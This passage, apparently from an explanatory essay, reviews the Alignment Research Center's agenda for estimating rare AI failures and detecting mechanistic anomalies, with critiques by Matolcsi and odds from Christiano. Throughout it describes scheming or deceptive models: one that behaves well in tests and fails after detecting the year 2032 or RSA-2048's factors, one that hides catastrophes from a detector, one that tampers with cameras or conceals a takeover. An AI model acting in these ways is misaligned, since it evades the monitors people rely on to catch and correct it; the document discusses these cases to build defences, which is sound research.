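- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

Property P is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them do is about

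(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 10 is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P should therefore have some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The 99% requirement allows explanations that make the property plausible without proving it. For example, among circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest randomly, about 37% have property P by chance. The only explanation available for these circuits is that they leave the first n bits unchanged, so V has to accept it. But the same explanation applies to the other 63%, which don't have the property. So even if the conjecture is true, an accepted explanation doesn't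 guarantee that a circuit has the property.

The evidence for the principle comes mostly from the history of mathematics. Winer's estimate for the function λ, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors, assumes that its values average zero and are uncorrelated. ARC noted in June 2026 that the first assumption had been proved and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. It implies that the sum of λ over the numbers up to x grows hardly faster than √x, as it would if each value were a coin flip. This confirms the assumption about the sum that the estimate needs, though it doesn't show that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are unrelated.

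David Matolcsi offers a possible counterexample. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), recommends his 2025 series of critical posts. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, we expect only about 10⁻²³ such tables of size 20, yet they exist. Matolcsi reports that ARC looked for a simple argument for the general pattern and found none. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

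Neural networks may also differ from the objects that mathematicians usually study. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version of the conjecture about random networks. Such a version requires a network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent, which isn't true of plain ReLU networks. By their formula, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting about 0.40 from each ReLU's output, so that it averages zero, makes the correlation shrink towards zero. For most activation functions, however, their argument requires the width to grow exponentially with depth.

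Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a setting for the conjecture, but they don't test it. They say that if the conjecture is false, we should expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models. ARC says it might change direction if someone refuted the conjecture, but it doubts that anyone can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true.

### What the estimator may take for granted

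An explanation might exist but take too much computation to find. Matolcsi worries about one version of this problem, in which an estimator wastes its computation rediscovering gravity. Another version involves facts that have no explanation inside the model.

In Matolcsi's example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation involves American history, which is not in the weights, so the estimator has to assume this regularity without explaining it. But an estimator allowed to do that could also assume that the model behaves well whenever asked. That would defeat the purpose, because a deceptive model could show exactly this pattern in tests.

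In 2025 ARC was still considering treating some logical facts as unexplained, such as the rule that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. ARC said in a 2026 reply to Matolcsi that it had dropped this idea. The estimator would now have to derive everything that follows from computation, including how much losing a queen reduces a particular program's chance of winning. It would take only facts about the outside data as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

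The distinction is reasonable, but ARC has not yet tested it. According to the reply, it could be tested soon after ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a game with fixed rules. Another ARC researcher first suggested setting the issue aside, but later conceded that no realistic application can avoid it, because any model capable enough to raise alignment concerns will have learned from real data.

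Tools and other people complicate matters further. If a model searches the web, its success depends on what is on the internet. ARC plans to represent such facts with learned models of the environment, which would also have to be accurate on new inputs.

### An average error and a particular network

ARC expects that whenever a heuristic estimate fails, a better argument can explain the failure, but the estimator may not have that argument yet. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi gives the example of estimating how often ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes a response of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities.

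A theorem limiting the estimator's error would remove the need to know whether it had missed an argument. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* does contain such theorems, but they limit the average error over networks with random weights. Leaving out a constant factor, they have the form

E_θ[(G(θ) − μ(θ))²] ≤ ε²,

where θ is the network's weights, μ(θ) is its true average output and G(θ) is the estimate.

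If ε is 0.01, the average squared error can be at most 0.0001. An estimator that is wrong by 10 for one network in a million and exactly right for the rest would satisfy this bound, because its average squared error would be 10²/1,000,000 = 0.0001.

The bound is still useful to someone who draws a network at random. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the squared error is at least t times its average is at most 1/t. An error of 0.1 is ten times ε, so its square is 100 times ε², and the chance of an error that large is at most 1%.

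A trained network is not a random draw. Let S be the set of networks that training might produce, and let p be the probability that random weights fall in S. The networks in S can't contribute more than the whole average, so

p · E[error² | θ in S] ≤ ε², and therefore E[error² | θ in S] ≤ ε²/p.

If p is one in a million, the limit on the average squared error within S is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, which allows a typical error of 10. Real training is far more selective. If an untrained network's answers are like coin flips, its chance of labelling 1,000 yes-or-no examples correctly is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. With p that small, the limit is about 10²⁹⁷, so the theorem gives no useful bound for networks that have learned those labels. The estimator may still be accurate for them, but proving it would take a different argument.

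The matching sampling principle would go further, since one version covers every set of weights and another averages over the random seeds of real training runs. Both versions are conjectures, and both still average the error over something. For example, if the error is averaged over seeds and a developer trains 1,000 models and releases the one with the lowest estimated risk, the limit on the average squared error can become 1,000 times as large.

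Training a model to lower the estimate selects even more strongly for underestimates. Gradient descent can lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer or by finding weights for which the estimator understates the risk. Matolcsi therefore argues that the estimator must be very reliable before anyone trains against it. A valid proof avoids this problem because a proven upper bound on the failure rate can't fall below the true rate, however much training lowers the bound.

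### Inputs that change and catastrophes that look normal

An estimate that is accurate on the test distribution can also be far too low for the inputs a model receives later. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose one test input in a billion looks as if it comes from 2032. The correct estimate of the failure rate on the test distribution is then one in a billion, but once 2032 arrives, the model could fail on nearly every input.

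Smaller changes matter too. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a model behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. As in the earlier example of three rare conditions, the estimate depends on whether the properties are independent. If they are, all three occur together in 8 prompts in a trillion, but if the same prompts tend to have all three, the rate could be up to 2 in 10,000. Here, though, we can't tell which is right from the model's weights, because the correlation depends on what people write.

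ARC held that the estimate only has to reflect the correlations the model itself has learned. Matolcsi considers this reasonable as a defence against a scheming model, which can only plan around what it knows. But such an estimate can't be relied on to predict ordinary accidents, because the model may have learned nothing about how often people will trigger them.

ARC's main response to changing inputs is to search for distributions on which the model is likely to fail, then train the model to lower its estimated probability of failure on them. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which a model will misbehave without having an example of the misbehaviour. The problem is harder still if the model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Any distribution that developers construct will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability,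 so even a perfect estimate would be too small to distinguish from noise during training. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method for this case but had not proposed one by 2025.

The catastrophe detector can also fail. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe on one input in 1,000, and the detector flags 99% of these catastrophes. If training removes every catastrophe the detector flags, the estimated rate falls to zero while the true rate is one in 100,000. The remaining catastrophes look harmless to the detector, perhaps because the model hid the evidence.

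In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could hide the takeover from the investigators. To make hiding harder, one could assume that people first shut down all AI systems and then investigate at the most revealing moment. Christiano thinks a method that could estimate this probability would solve most of the problem, but calls it "far from bulletproof".

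Proofs have the same weakness if they rely on the same detector or the wrong inputs. But a proof that covers every possible input has an advantage, because it still holds when the input distribution changes.

### Flagging an unfamiliar reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect bad behaviour without requiring anyone to define a catastrophe in advance (Filan 2023, an interview with ARC's Mark Xu). It would run alongside a model and raise an alarm when the model produces an output for a different reason than usual.

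The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In a version of this example where an AI guards the diamond, the method would work as follows:

1. Collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody has tampered with them.
2. Find an explanation of why the AI's actions lead the cameras to show the diamond. In these cases, the reason is that the diamond is there.
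3. When the AI proposes new actions, check whether the same explanation accounts for what the cameras will show.
4. If it doesn't, for instance because the AI would feed the cameras a fake picture, block the actions.

An unusual reason is not necessarily a bad one. In an example from Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but in a way that never occurred in the original cases. Matolcsi suspects that even a slightly different drill could set off a false alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations.

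Defining the "usual reason" more broadly would reduce false alarms but could miss real betrayals. A scheming AI might protect the diamond during training because this helps it gain power later, and then steal the diamond for the same broad reason, because stealing it now helps it gain power.

ARC's proposed solution relies on half-finished tampering making the cameras disagree. Deleting half of an honest AI's planned actions may make the diamond disappear, but all the cameras should still show the same thing. Deleting half of a tampering AI's planned actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. The solution fails when the robber tampers with the cameras. An honest AI that defends every camera would then look like it was tampering, because deleting half its actions leaves half the cameras undefended. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged this problem and had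 no solution.

ARC also considered an easier case, in which an anomaly is any disagreement between a fast, untrusted model and a slow, trusted one. This makes the goal precise, but the detector must be as fast as the untrusted model, so it can't run the trusted one and would have to predict its answer from the untrusted model's internals. Matolcsi sees little hope of this in general. For example, a chess network and a search through every possible game may often choose the same move, but their calculations have almost nothing in common.

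Experiments have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models that misbehave in particular contexts. No detector worked on every model and task. These detectors flag unusual activations and don't use the kind of explanation that ARC hopes to find, so the result is only weak evidence about ARC's version of anomaly detection.

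Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had stated that version as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Some of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside while it worked on explanations themselves.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds to the claim that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main evidence is that mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, and ARC hopes it can find their explanations too.

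He gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which would also require it to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

Matolcsi puts the chance of the ambitious plan working at about 0%, and recalls that colleagues at ARC usually said 10–20%. Christiano argues that the work is worth doing even if it is unlikely to succeed. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He expects ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

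The small networks in AlgZoo, including the one with 432 weights, are a more immediate test. Christiano says explaining them would be "a huge milestone".
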